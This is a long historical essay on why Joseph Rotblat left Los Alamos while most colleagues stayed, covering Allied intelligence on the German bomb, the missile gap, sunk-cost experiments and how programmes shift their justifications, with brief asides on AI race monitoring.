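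In the same month as the German decision, Arthur Compton wrote to Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's science adviser, that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they would probably be dropping atomic bombs on the United States in 1943. Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany. He assumed that the Germans were as clever as his own colleagues and had started earlier.

### What the Allies knew, and when

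The British had better sources in Germany than the Americans had, among them Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian chemist who worked for a scientific publisher. The British found it suspiciously easy to keep track of Heisenberg, and they saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would need. By the end of 1943 they had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress, and they told Groves's intelligence staff.

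Groves agreed that a German atomic weapon was unlikely, but in January 1944 he wrote to the British field marshal John Dill that the evidence was "indirect and negative". He would not accept the conclusion as final until someone had explained the reports that Germany had enough raw material. In February Stimson, the Secretary of War, told a few congressmen that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. In June, at least four months before Chadwick spoke to Rotblat, Stimson told some of the same men that the country *had been* in a serious race at the beginning.

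Groves also sent an intelligence mission, Alsos, to investigate the German programme. It followed the Allied armies through Italy, France and Germany. Colonel Boris Pash commanded it, and its chief scientist was Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist who knew many of the German scientists personally. Germany was accumulating heavy water, which was a worrying hint because, according to The New York Review of Books, nobody could think of any use for it except a chain reaction.

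Clues from Paris and the Philips factory in Eindhoven led the team to the University of Strasbourg in November 1944. The Concord Review's *A German Bomb* (2023) describes agents retrieving unburned scraps of scientific papers from a stove chimney. The man they most wanted, Heisenberg's collaborator Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, was away, but he had left his calculations and letters behind. According to HistoryNet, Goudsmit and a colleague began reading the papers in their tent. Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not likely to have one in a reasonable time.

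Even he wanted confirmation, and it came in April 1945, when Alsos found a failed reactor experiment in the village of Haigerloch. NIST, the American standards agency, calls the experiment the culmination of the German programme. The Allies also captured most of the German uranium that month.

If Chadwick gave Rotblat the news in October, as Rotblat insisted, it cannot have come from the Strasbourg papers, which were found in late November. It may have come from the British assessment, by then about ten months old. The Department of Energy's date of November makes Strasbourg a possible source, but only barely. So Rotblat may well have left because of evidence that Groves had already seen and found insufficient.

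### Did Groves hold back the news?

Norris, who wrote a biography of Groves, says in a comment on Wellerstein's post that Groves was finally convinced around the beginning of December 1944 that the German programme was no longer a threat. According to Norris, Groves tried to limit the news so that the scientists would keep working, but Goudsmit probably passed some of it on when he got back. Norris knows the subject well, but he cites no document for the claim.

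The order forbidding Rotblat to explain his departure is consistent with it. Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear war planner and later a whistleblower, wrote that the authorities threatened Rotblat with deportation to keep him from inspiring others to follow him. But Ellsberg was a schoolboy in 1944, and accounts of the threat differ.

Groves was also secretive in general. In *Robert S. Norris' Interview* (2013), Norris describes how plutonium travelled from Hanford to Los Alamos. One convoy drove it to Utah without knowing where it would go next, and handed it to a second convoy that did not know where it had come from. Groves therefore probably needed no special reason to keep intelligence reports from physicists.

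Arjun Makhijani (1995) argues in *"Always" the Target?* that Groves used the fear of a German bomb to drive his team. As early as May 1943, a committee that included Groves discussed dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet, partly because the Germans would learn more from a bomb that failed to explode than the Japanese would. Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told Makhijani he was "amazed" when he learned of this fifty years later. He had believed that Germany was the first target until it surrendered, as had Glenn Seaborg, whose team first isolated plutonium. Their surprise is good evidence that the project's leaders withheld information about targets from scientists, though it doesn't show what the scientists had heard about Alsos.

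Groves may also have had honest doubts. He does not seem to have been fully satisfied until the Allies held the German scientists and their materials in the spring of 1945, and by that standard the December news was premature. He probably limited the spread of the news, but the evidence for his motive is mostly Norris's word.

If Rotblat got his intelligence about the German programme from his friend, the head of the British mission, the scientists who stayed had less to go on than people often assume, because most of them had no such source. A reader named Pablo, replying to Belfield's essay, says that Rotblat acted on information available to every other scientist at Los Alamos. They could all see how hard the work was, but most of them would not have had this intelligence.

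### Rotblat's inference

Before he saw any intelligence, Rotblat had reasoned that if the Americans were still far from a bomb, Germany could hardly be close. The cost of the American project supports his reasoning. The MAUD Committee's 1941 estimate of the cost of a bomb would not have covered K-25, just one of the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge. Germany might have been able to afford a bomb at the MAUD price, but not at the real price.

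Scientists in a struggling programme can infer that a poorer rival is probably struggling more, but they can infer little about a richer one. German physicists found the bomb too hard for Germany and wrongly concluded that the Americans could not have managed it either. After Germany surrendered, the British held ten of them at Farm Hall, a country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. *What Did the Nazis Know About the Manhattan Project* (2013) reproduces their reaction to the news of Hiroshima. Heisenberg suggested that some American dilettante had bluffed his own government, and Weizsäcker did not think the bomb had anything to do with uranium.

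The inference also assumes that the rival has to do the work the same way. Rotblat's worry about a German shortcut had some basis. Oppenheimer raised the possibility that someone might learn to enrich uranium "in a kitchen sink", and there were other methods, such as the gas centrifuge, that the Americans never got to work during the war.

### What does an empty search prove?

Failing to find a programme is evidence that there isn't one, though Groves was right that it is not proof. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a programme if one existed.

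Suppose that before the search there is a 30% chance that a serious programme exists. In 1,000 such situations, 300 would have a programme and 700 would not. A search that would find a programme half the time misses 150 of the 300, and it also finds nothing in the other 700. So of the 850 searches that come back empty, 150 have missed a real programme, which is about 18%. A search that would find a programme 98% of the time misses only 6, so under 1% of its 706 empty results are wrong.

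The general formula, assuming that the search never raises a false alarm, is

P = q(1 − s) / [q(1 − s) + (1 − q)]

where q is the chance of a programme before the search, s is the chance that the search would find it, and P is the chance that remains after the search finds nothing.

Searching again helps only if the new search could find what the first one missed. If six independent searches each had a 50% chance of finding an existing programme and all found nothing, the 30% probability would also fall below 1%, but it would not fall that far after six searches of the same empty building.

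With the numbers first used in the threshold model, the work is justified only if the rival has more than a 10% chance of finishing first. If any serious rival programme would be sure to finish first, the work is still justified after the poor search, which leaves an 18% chance that such a programme exists, but not after the good search, which leaves a 1% chance.

By 1944 the Allies could search effectively because their own project had taught them what to look for. Building a bomb the American way required plants the size of Hanford and Oak Ridge. The Alsos mission found none, and it also tested river water for the radioactivity that a large reactor would leave behind. The absence of such plants became stronger evidence against a German bomb as the Allies learned how hard a bomb was to build.

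But such a search would miss a shortcut, because a shortcut needs no enormous plants. Suppose that 280 of the 300 cases are large programmes, which the search finds 98% of the time, and the other 20 are shortcuts, which it finds only 10% of the time. The search then misses about 6 large programmes and 18 shortcuts. If it finds nothing, the chance that a programme exists falls from 30% to about 3%, and roughly three-quarters of that remaining chance comes from shortcuts. Against an enemy as bad as Hitler, 3% might be enough to justify going on.

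This may explain why Rotblat kept working through the summer of 1944 and why he stopped when he did. More failed searches for a shortcut would not have removed his worry, since there could always be one that nobody had found. But Chadwick told him of a report that the Germans had abandoned the project, and a country that isn't trying to build a bomb will not stumble on an easy way to do it. The Strasbourg papers were valuable for a similar reason, because they showed what the German physicists were doing.

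### Why agencies overestimate

An intelligence officer who overlooks an enemy weapon may be responsible for a catastrophe, while one who warns of a weapon that does not exist has probably only helped to waste some money. If a missed threat does 100 units of harm and a false alarm does 5, it makes sense to act on any threat with a probability above about 5%. In a reply to a reader, Belfield adds that exaggerating threats brings funding to armed forces and their suppliers.

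It can be reasonable to act as if a rival has a weapon even when the probability is small, but it is a mistake to then conclude that the rival probably has one. The harm that would follow from being wrong should affect what people do about an estimate, but not the estimate itself. If an intelligence agency raises its figure to be safe, and the minister who reads it adds another margin for safety, they have counted the same danger twice. A false alarm also does more harm than wasting money if the response is to build a weapon that would not otherwise have existed.

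People who run a programme have further reasons to misjudge its rival. Compton's 1942 warning was probably sincere, but it also supported his wish to speed up the American project. Groves ran the bomb project and also controlled the search for the German one, so he decided when the threat that justified his own project had gone. Pride can instead lead people to underestimate a rival. Time reported Goudsmit's testimony to the Senate that top German physicists had thought atomic weapons "a hundred years away" and had believed the Allies were even further behind.

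But leaving the builders out altogether would be a mistake, because nobody else knows what a programme looks like. The Department of Energy says that Alsos members were told no details of the Manhattan Project, in case the Germans captured them. That must have made it harder for them to recognise what they found. It seems better for the builders to describe what a rival would need and for someone else to judge whether the rival has it.

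### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. A month later the Gaither Report, written for the US government, warned of a "missile gap". Ellsberg was then a young analyst at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. He recalled that in 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred ICBMs, perhaps as early as 1959 and almost certainly by 1960–61, with thousands to follow. A few hundred might have destroyed most American bombers on the ground. By his account, a new estimate in 1961 put the Soviet total at four, when the United States had about forty.

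Belfield tells this story alongside that of the German bomb, and mentions two other bad estimates.

| Soviet weapon | American estimate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range bombers | Hundreds, in estimates of 1954–57 | 30 M-4 bombers in 1956, and only 93 ever built |
| ICBMs | Several hundred by 1960–61 | Four in 1961 |
| Atomic bomb | About ten years to build | First test in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima |

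The figure of four comes from Ellsberg's memoir, which he wrote decades later as an opponent of nuclear weapons. But even if the true number was several times higher, the forecast was still far too high.

Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Army and Navy had doubted the gap, but the missile planners paid them little attention. Secrecy also helped the mistake last, because the government classified the 1961 estimate above Top Secret. Ellsberg blamed his own access to secrets. The estimates he read were wrong, and he trusted them more because they were classified.

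The last row of the table shows the opposite error. The Americans expected the Soviets to need a decade because they knew how hard the bomb had been to build. Rotblat had reasoned similarly about Germany, but here the inference failed because Soviet spies had copied much of the American work. Builders cannot reliably judge a rival's progress from their own difficulties if the rival can steal their results.

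Some of Belfield's readers thought he had drawn too much from his examples. One, Christian, saw hindsight bias, arguing that a Nazi bomb was a real possibility in 1939 and that it was right to weigh how bad one would be, even though it never came. Belfield agreed that the scientists were arguably right to start, given what they knew, but was more struck that learning the truth in 1944 and 1961 did not stop the build-up. Another reader, Stefan, objected that both main cases support the same conclusion, while cases on the other side get only a brief mention. Belfield conceded this, saying he had meant to show that people can race when nobody is racing against them, and that someone should still study whether this happens more often than underestimating a real rival.

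A rival may also keep racing after the other side has publicly stopped. In November 1969, President Nixon announced the end of the American biological weapons programme. The Soviets assumed the Americans would cheat on the treaty banning such weapons and, at least partly for that reason, built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

### Signs that a threat has receded

Four kinds of evidence bear on whether a rival has really dropped out.

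**Capability** is what the rival can do now. In late 1944 Germany had no working reactor and no enrichment plant. Capability is usually the easiest sign to observe, and it is what comparisons of American and Chinese AI models are meant to measure.

**Intent** is whether the rival is trying. Ellsberg thought the four missiles were evidence of Soviet intent, because the Soviets could have built many more in the years when a surprise attack might have worked, and chose not to. But intent is easy to misread, even with the documents in hand. According to Physics Today (1990), Goudsmit clung to the mistaken idea that the Germans thought an atomic bomb would be a reactor running out of control. He was right that they had no bomb but wrong about what they understood, which matters a great deal in judging whether they might try again.

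**Resources** are what a serious attempt would need, such as uranium, heavy water, factories and skilled people. A government can change its mind much faster than it can build a plant like Hanford. For AI, Belfield suggests watching government spending, where large amounts of computing power are and how they are used, and whether leading researchers suddenly stop publishing.

**Time to recover** is how long the rival would need to become dangerous again if it changed its mind. By the end of 1944, Germany needed years to build a bomb and had only months left in the war. The Soviet Union had few missiles in 1961, but it had a tested design and the means to build many more, so the threat had shrunk but not gone away.

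A rival's recovery time matters only in comparison with one's own. A project that could restart in six months can safely stop if its rival would need three years, provided its leaders would notice the rival starting again.

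## Why did most of Rotblat's colleagues stay?

After Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, everyone at Los Alamos knew that Hitler would not get a bomb, even without Chadwick's intelligence reports. Many of the scientists had joined for the same reason as Rotblat, but they kept working on the bomb, which was still ten weeks from its first test.

In his 1985 essay, Rotblat gave several reasons why his colleagues stayed, based on conversations he had before he resigned and much later. The reason he heard most often was curiosity. People wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others were willing to wait until the end of the war with Japan, because the bomb might save many American lives. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped when the German threat disappeared, but feared that taking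 a stand alone would harm their careers. Rotblat thought that these people, who at least had a social conscience, were a minority, and that most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

Rotblat was poorly placed to survey his colleagues' reasons for staying. After he asked to leave, security officers forbade him to discuss the matter, and by the time of the later conversations everyone knew about Hiroshima. But several of those who stayed have described their own reasons.

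### Japan, careers and leaving it to others

The war with Japan clearly mattered to some of them. Harold Agnew, who later ran Los Alamos, had lost many of his high-school friends in the war. In the San Diego Reader's *Scientists look back on the bomb 40 years later*, he recalls that people at the laboratory knew well what had happened to the New Mexico National Guard, which surrendered in the Philippines in 1942 and was forced on the Bataan Death March.

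Hans Bethe also defended the bomb by pointing to Japan. In *Physicist Recalls Scientists' Attitudes About the A-Bomb* (Christian Science Monitor, 1995), he said he had no regrets and that the bomb had saved far more Japanese lives than American ones, because the fire-bombing of Japanese cities would probably have continued for months. In a news report reposted on the Nuclear Weapon Archive, he said there was never any chance of the bomb going unused, even though it was meant for Germany. Bethe made these judgments about the bomb's effects long after the war. He may have thought the same in May 1945, but his later judgments don't show that this was why he stayed.

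None of the scientists quoted here who stayed admits to fearing for their career. We would expect that whether or not the fear was common, so the evidence that it kept scientists on the project is mostly Rotblat's word.

Leaving the decision to others can be a principle, although it sounds like indifference in Rotblat's essay. Victor Weisskopf, a physicist who had come to America from Europe in 1937, defended a version of it in a mid-1980s radio interview, *Should Scientists Be Responsible For What They Create* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting). He said that the government and the people who elect it are responsible for how they apply science, while scientists have a duty to warn them of the consequences. He compared himself to a drafted soldier, who is responsible for the people he shoots but need not feel guilty. He had wanted the government to drop the first bomb on an uninhabited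 area, but he still thought the work had been necessary and said he would do it again in the same circumstances.

In *The Los Alamos years*, Weisskopf (1967) wrote that physicists had feared the weapon in enemy hands but were also attracted by the "unique challenge" of working with nuclear reactions on a large scale. That attraction remained after Germany's defeat ended the fear.

### Robert Wilson's meeting

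Robert Wilson, who headed the research division at Los Alamos and had been a pacifist before the war, did raise the question. In early 1945 he put up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget", meaning the bomb. Oppenheimer called him in and advised against it. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview*, recorded in 1982, Wilson says Oppenheimer warned him of trouble with the security officers. Wilson replied that the meeting was none of their business and invited Oppenheimer to attend.

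Oppenheimer came, and by Wilson's account he dominated the discussion. The group asked why they were still building a bomb when the war in Europe was won, or nearly won. Oppenheimer pointed out that delegates would soon meet in San Francisco to set up the United Nations, and that they might be planning the peace without knowing about the bomb. Wilson and his friends also suspected that the military would keep the weapon secret after the war unless somebody demonstrated it first. They agreed to finish the bomb and demonstrate it.

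Wilson's memory of the details was vague. In 1982 he thought about twenty people had come, on a cold day between January and April. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Day After Trinity*, a documentary from about the same time, he said between thirty and fifty. But he described the argument the same way both times. In 1982 he called its result a "rationalization".

The argument had some merit, because a government could hardly plan for nuclear weapons without knowing that they existed. But it implied a deadline, which the project missed. The San Francisco conference opened on 25 April and the delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June, nearly three weeks before the first test. Although the organisation did not formally exist until October, after Hiroshima, the delegates had done their planning without knowing about the bomb, which is what Wilson's group had wanted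 to prevent. Nobody seems to have called a second meeting to ask whether their reason for continuing still held.

Wilson came to regret staying. He says in the film that he would like to think he would have walked away when Germany was defeated, and that he cannot understand why he did not, given everything he believed. At the time the idea "simply was not in the air", and he knew of nobody who had left or suggested leaving.

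According to CERN Courier, Rotblat had worked in Wilson's cyclotron group. Wilson wasn't strictly wrong, because he was talking about the time of the German surrender, about five months after Rotblat left. But if he had known why Rotblat left, he would surely have mentioned it. The order to keep quiet seems to have kept those who stayed from learning of the one example that might have led them to consider leaving.

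### Not thinking about it

Some of those who stayed say they never considered whether to go on. Richard Feynman was a young theorist at Los Alamos. In *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out*, the transcript of a 1981 BBC interview, he says that he started the work because of the German danger, and that people who have taken on a project like that keep trying to make it succeed. He says it did not occur to him to reconsider when Germany was defeated ("I simply didn't think, okay?"), and he calls this immoral.

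Frank Oppenheimer, Robert's brother and a physicist on the project, describes something similar in the documentary. He says most of the fervour for the bomb had been anti-fascist, but nobody slowed down when Germany surrendered. He says this was because "the machinery had caught us in its trap", not because they understood what the bomb would mean for the war with Japan.

By then people had little time to think. The film's narrator says that the laboratory moved to a six-day week shortly after American intelligence learned, in late 1944, that the German effort had failed. Wilson remembers working almost every night until he nearly dropped. The faster pace doesn't prove that anyone had forgotten the reason for the work, since people who wanted to end the war with Japan would have hurried too. But exhausted people working toward a test date are unlikely to ask whether the test should happen.

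Feynman, Wilson and Frank Oppenheimer all spoke more than thirty years later, when regret was respectable, and may have made themselves sound more thoughtless than they were. Other veterans rejected such expressions of regret. In the second part of the film *The Day after Trinity* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting), the physicist Freeman Dyson recalls how angry many of them were when Robert Oppenheimer said that physicists had "known sin". They thought they had done honest technical work to win a war, and were no guiltier than anyone else who made weapons for it.

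### "Technically sweet"

Oppenheimer's best-known remark about scientists' motives comes from his 1954 security hearing, held by the Atomic Energy Commission to decide whether he should keep his access to secrets. He was being questioned about the hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission bomb to set off a much larger fusion explosion. Enrico Fermi had suggested the idea to Edward Teller in 1941, but, according to Physics Today's *Hans in war and peace*, it was clear from the start that any design would have serious problems. In October 1949 a committee of scientific advisers chaired by Oppenheimer recommended against developing the bomb. Then, in early 1951, Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked as if it would work.

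Oppenheimer testified that the 1949 hydrogen bomb programme was "a tortured thing", so people could argue against wanting the weapon even if they could have it. He said the 1951 design was so technically "sweet" that they could no longer argue this. In his words, "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", and you argue about what to do with it only after it has worked.

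He said this to explain his change of mind about the hydrogen bomb, though people often quote it as a description of wartime Los Alamos. He added that it had been the same with the atomic bomb, because he did not think anyone had opposed making it. That is roughly true, though he had attended a meeting where people asked whether to continue.

The motive he describes differs slightly from the curiosity Rotblat reported. A curious physicist wants to know whether the bomb will explode, and one successful test satisfies that curiosity. Someone attracted by a sweet design already expects it to work and wants to see it built because the solution is so good. The attraction also affects which arguments people are willing to hear. The ethical case against the hydrogen bomb was the same in 1951 as in 1949, but it was easier to make in 1949, when the design was bad.

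A better reason to change one's mind about a weapon when its design improves is that the rival becomes more dangerous, since Soviet physicists can probably find a workable design if American physicists can. Someone who reasons like this would still argue about the weapon before building it, but Oppenheimer says in his remark about sweetness that the argument comes afterwards.

### Experiments on persistence

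Psychologists call it escalation of commitment when people put more into a failing or pointless course of action because of what they have already put in. The money, time or effort they can't recover is the sunk cost. Barry Staw reported his classic experiment on this in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976).

Staw asked 240 business students to play the finance chief of a struggling company. Half chose which of two divisions would get an extra $10 million for research, and then learned how that division had done over the next five years. The other half learned that a predecessor had made the choice. All the students then divided another $20 million between the two divisions. The table shows the average amount, in millions of dollars, that they gave to the division chosen the first time.

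| Who made the first choice | Division then did badly | Division then did well |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 13.1 | 9.2 |
| A predecessor | 9.4 | 8.4 |

The students who had made the bad choice themselves gave the division nearly $4 million more than those who had inherited that choice. It might be sensible to give more to a division in trouble, but that applies equally to both groups, so it doesn't explain the difference. Staw's explanation was that people want to justify their earlier decisions.

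Rotblat seems to have done the opposite. He told Martin Sherwin that he probably felt more responsible than his colleagues because he had started work on the bomb in Liverpool on his own initiative, and he offered this as one explanation of why he left and they did not. One person's case cannot refute an average, but the difference may have a simple explanation. Staw's students could only take money away from the division by admitting that they had chosen badly, whereas Rotblat could leave without admitting a mistake, because the threat had gone and his decision in 1939 might still have been right.

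Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer tested sunk costs more directly in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985). They asked people to imagine running an aircraft company that had spent most of a $10 million research budget on a plane that radar could not detect. The project was 90% complete when a competitor began selling a radar-invisible plane that was faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 people, 41 (85%) said they would spend the last 10% of the money to finish. Another 60 people read a version with the same competitor, but in which the company had not started work on its own plane and an employee suggested using the last $1 million to develop one. Of these, 10 (17%) would have gone ahead.

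This case resembles the atomic bomb project more than Staw's experiment does, because an event outside the company had made the work pointless, though nothing was wrong with the work itself.

Donald Conlon and Howard Garland saw a problem with the design. A company that has spent 90% of its budget has usually also done 90% of the work, so the result might come from being nearly finished rather than from having spent so much. In *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions* (1993), they varied the two separately. People were more willing to continue when the project was nearer completion, but the amount already spent made little difference.

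Scientists may have stayed at Los Alamos in large part because the bomb was nearly finished. When Rotblat asked to leave, the laboratory was still struggling with implosion. Wilson says that he and his colleagues understood only at the end of the war that the Germans had got nowhere, and by then a test was weeks away. Rotblat might have found it harder to leave if he had heard the news in May.

Later research has mostly confirmed that the effects are real, though not always large. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), a meta-analysis of several decades of studies by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues, found that on average people persisted more when they had spent more and when they were responsible for the original decision. Conlon and Garland's result therefore did not rule out a sunk-cost effect.

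The biggest replication, part of the Many Labs project that Richard Klein and colleagues published in 2014, tested more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. Participants imagined having a ticket to an important football game on a freezing day. Those who imagined having paid for it were more inclined to go than those who imagined getting it free, by about 0.3 of a standard deviation. The average person with a paid ticket was therefore keener to go than about 62% of the people with free ones. The effect is real but modest, far smaller than the gap between 85% and 17%.

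When people can lose real money, the effect may be smaller still. In *Searching for the Sunk Cost Fallacy* (2007), Daniel Friedman and colleagues had people play a computer game in which they dug for treasure and could pay to move to another island. If sunk costs mattered, players should have stayed longer on islands that had cost more to reach. They found the effect "surprisingly small and erratic".

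The experiments make it plausible that the Los Alamos scientists were reluctant to abandon work they had nearly finished, but they can't show how much this reluctance explains why the scientists stayed. An important difference is that every participant in the experiments had to decide whether to continue, whereas Feynman says he never asked himself that question.

### The Shoreham nuclear plant

Organisations can find it even harder to stop than individuals. Jerry Ross and Barry Staw studied one case in *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (1993). In 1966 the Long Island Lighting Company, an electricity supplier in New York State, announced that it would build a nuclear power station at Shoreham for about $75 million. It abandoned the plant in 1989 after spending more than $5 billion. The reactor had run at low power in tests but never supplied electricity commercially.

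The Shoreham plant looked like a good investment at first. Costs rose as the work fell behind schedule and safety rules changed, especially after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The new rules required an evacuation plan, and in 1983 Suffolk County decided that no plan could work because Long Island had too few roads off it. The company continued with the project. Its managers had defended the plant in public for years, and the company had invested so much in it that writing it off could have bankrupted the company.

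By the end, the managers may have been right, from the company's point of view, to keep building. A company that will probably go bankrupt if it stops may do better to gamble on finishing, even if everyone else would be better off without the plant. The company stopped when New York State offered a deal it could survive. The state bought the plant for one dollar, and the company recovered much of its spending through higher electricity prices.

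The Los Alamos scientists did not face bankruptcy, and most of them could have gone back to a university. But as at Shoreham, each further step looked small compared with what had already been done. At Shoreham, the steps kept turning out to be bigger than expected. When managers keep estimating that a project needs just one more year, they should eventually doubt the estimate.

### When is it reasonable to stay?

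Finishing something can be right even if starting it was a mistake. Suppose a power station has cost $900 million, needs another $100 million, and will be worth $300 million once finished. It is a terrible investment, but the owner should finish it, because another $100 million buys something worth $300 million. In this case, it is rational to continue because the project is nearly finished.

Being nearly finished is a much weaker reason to continue building a bomb than to continue an ordinary project. The main harm from building an unneeded power station is wasted money, and there is less left to waste as the work goes on, but a weapon does most of its harm after it is finished. In May 1945 the Manhattan Project was ten weeks from a test and had spent most of what the first bombs would cost, but nearly all the harm they could do was still to come.

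A new reason for staying can also be sound. If an invasion of Japan would have killed hundreds of thousands of people and only the bomb could have prevented it, a scientist who had joined because of Hitler could reasonably stay.

Others may have stayed to have some influence. Weisskopf told students that intelligent people should work in arms laboratories because they might point out that certain weapons were senseless. One physicist leaving a town of about 6,000 people would hardly have delayed the bomb, while a division head who stayed could at least hold a meeting. But Weisskopf and Wilson both wanted the bomb demonstrated before any attack on a city, and no demonstration was held.

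People who are escalating will give these same reasons, and will often believe them, so their stated reasons are weak evidence. It is better to look at what they and others do.

| Reason for staying | What supports it | What suggests escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing is cheap | Estimates of the remaining cost and harm hold steady, and a newcomer would also choose to finish | The estimates keep rising, and only the people who started the work want to finish it |
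| There is a new reason | They would have joined for it, and they change the work to suit it | It appears just as the old reason fails, and the work goes on exactly as before |
| Staying gives influence | They said in advance what they hoped to change and by when, and some of it changes | Nothing changes, and they keep putting off the date for leaving |

Arkes and Blumer's experiment in effect tests the first row. Most people who had nearly finished the plane wanted to complete it, but few people with nothing invested would have started. No single sign is conclusive, because a good reason can appear at a suspicious time.

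The war with Japan was a fairly good reason to stay by these standards. It had begun in 1941, and by Agnew's account people at Los Alamos were well aware of the surrender in the Philippines and the Bataan Death March, so nobody needed to invent this reason when Germany was defeated. The reason Wilson's group agreed on was weaker, because the work went on unchanged after the date on which that reason depended. Feynman had no new reason to examine, so someone would first have had to ask him why he was still there.

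## What happens to the reasons for a programme when the first threat goes?

Most physicists at Los Alamos had joined because of the German threat. The officials who ran the project had other reasons, some of which they had held for years by the time Germany dropped out of the race. So in late 1944 Groves could still see a purpose for the bomb when Rotblat no longer did.

### The bomb's successive reasons

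Fear of a German bomb gave the Manhattan Project its urgency. According to Makhijani, Groves got access to the highest wartime priority rating, AAA, in September 1942, and at times the project used more of these ratings than all other programmes combined. In August 1943 the Military Policy Committee, the small group that supervised the project, still thought that Germany might finish first, in which case the United States might have to endure the first atomic attacks before it could reply.

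But officials also wanted a weapon they could use. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's official account, published in August 1945, describes a planning meeting held eleven days after Pearl Harbor. James Conant, one of the project's civilian heads, said there that only the military value of atomic bombs could justify an all-out effort. In a March 1942 memo, Vannevar Bush told Roosevelt that using the bomb might decide the war, and that it would be very serious if the enemy had it first. Only the second reason would disappear if the enemy had no programme.

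The earliest known discussion of a target is in the Military Policy Committee's *Minutes of Meetings* for 5 May 1943. The five men present, including Bush, Conant and Groves, spent most of the meeting on practical matters such as heavy-water production and a story to leak to make people near Los Alamos less curious. The last item was where to use the first bomb. The general view was that it should be used on the Japanese fleet at Truk, a naval base in the Pacific. General Styer suggested Tokyo, but others wanted the target to be in deep water, so that nobody could easily salvage the bomb if it failed to explode.

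The target discussion takes up only a few lines at the end of a long agenda, two years before there was a bomb to drop, so it was not a settled plan. But the minutes don't record anyone objecting that the project had been started because of Germany. The German threat also explains why the meeting chose Japan over Germany as the target, since a bomb that failed to explode would have been most useful to a country building its own.

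Later decisions suited an attack on Japan better than one on Germany. In late 1943 the project chose to drop the bomb from the B-29, an American plane that the air force never intended to use in Europe. The official historians Hewlett and Anderson took this as a sign that Japan was already the target. Another possible explanation is that the Army Air Forces wanted an American plane. The British Lancaster could probably have carried the bomb, but when Groves mentioned it as a fallback, General Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces, insisted on an American one.

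In September 1944, two months before the Alsos mission reached Strasbourg, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan "after mature consideration" (*The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, 1944). They also agreed that their countries should keep developing atomic energy together, for military and commercial purposes, after Japan's defeat.

In April 1945 Groves wrote to Stimson that the target "was always expected to be Japan". This is too strong. Groves himself recalled in the 1960s that Roosevelt, alarmed by the German counter-attack in the Ardennes, had asked him at the end of December 1944 whether he could bomb Germany as well. Groves advised against it, partly because there were no B-29s in Europe. Makhijani (2025) makes a similar mistake in *The Nuclear Road Not Taken* when he dates the end of Germany as a target to May 1943, since Roosevelt evidently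 still considered it a possible target more than a year later.

By the summer of 1945 the official reason for the programme was to end the war with Japan. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, officials thought that a blockade with conventional bombing would take too long and that an invasion would cause too many casualties, and few believed that a demonstration would persuade Japan to surrender. A Soviet declaration of war might have done so, but Stalin would then have expected a share in running Japan.

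The worry about Stalin belongs with a reason that officials mostly kept private, gaining an advantage over the Soviet Union. It had little to do with saving lives. By Rotblat's account, Groves mentioned that reason at dinner in March 1944. Groves told Oppenheimer's security hearing in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy since about two weeks after he took charge in 1942. By 1954 that view reflected well on him, so he may have claimed to have held it earlier than he did. Historians still disagree about how much the Soviet Union mattered in the decision to use the bomb.

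Officials also worried about having to account for the money. Makhijani quotes a War Department official, Jack Madigan, who joked that if the project succeeded, Congress would not investigate it, and if it failed, Congress would not investigate anything else. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt that failure would bring "relentless investigation and criticism". Byrnes soon became Truman's representative on the Interim Committee. According to his biographer David Robertson, he wanted the bomb used quickly to "show results". Truman would have understood this concern, since he had tried to investigate the project himself as a senator.

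| Reason for the bomb | Early evidence of it | What would have ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Germany might get one | 1939 | News that Germany had no serious programme |
| It could help defeat Japan | May 1943 | Japan's surrender |
| The spending needed a result | 1944 | A bomb that worked |
| It would give an advantage over the Soviet Union | 1942 by Groves's account, 1944 by Rotblat's | Nothing anyone could foresee |

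Germany could drop out of the race and Japan could surrender. But only finishing the bomb would end the worry about spending, and an advantage over the Soviet Union would be useful for as long as the Soviet Union existed. The project's new reasons were therefore much harder to remove than its original one, which could have disappeared with a piece of news.

### Telling a new justification from a rationalisation

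Rationale substitution means continuing a programme for a new reason after the original reason has gone. It can be honest. An army hospital, for example, can justifiably stay open after a war to treat civilians. But people who want to continue a programme will look for a new reason, and if they consider enough possibilities, they will probably find one.

Suppose a project ought to stop, but there are ten possible reasons for continuing it, all bad, and each has a 20% chance of looking convincing. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one reason looks convincing is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A single reason picked in advance would have only a 20% chance. A convincing reason is therefore much weaker evidence for continuing if people searched through many reasons to find it.

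Four questions help to separate an honest new justification from a rationalisation:

1. Did anyone state the new reason before the old one failed?
2. Would it have justified starting the programme?
3. Did people examine it as hard as they had examined the original reason?
4. Did the plan change to fit it?

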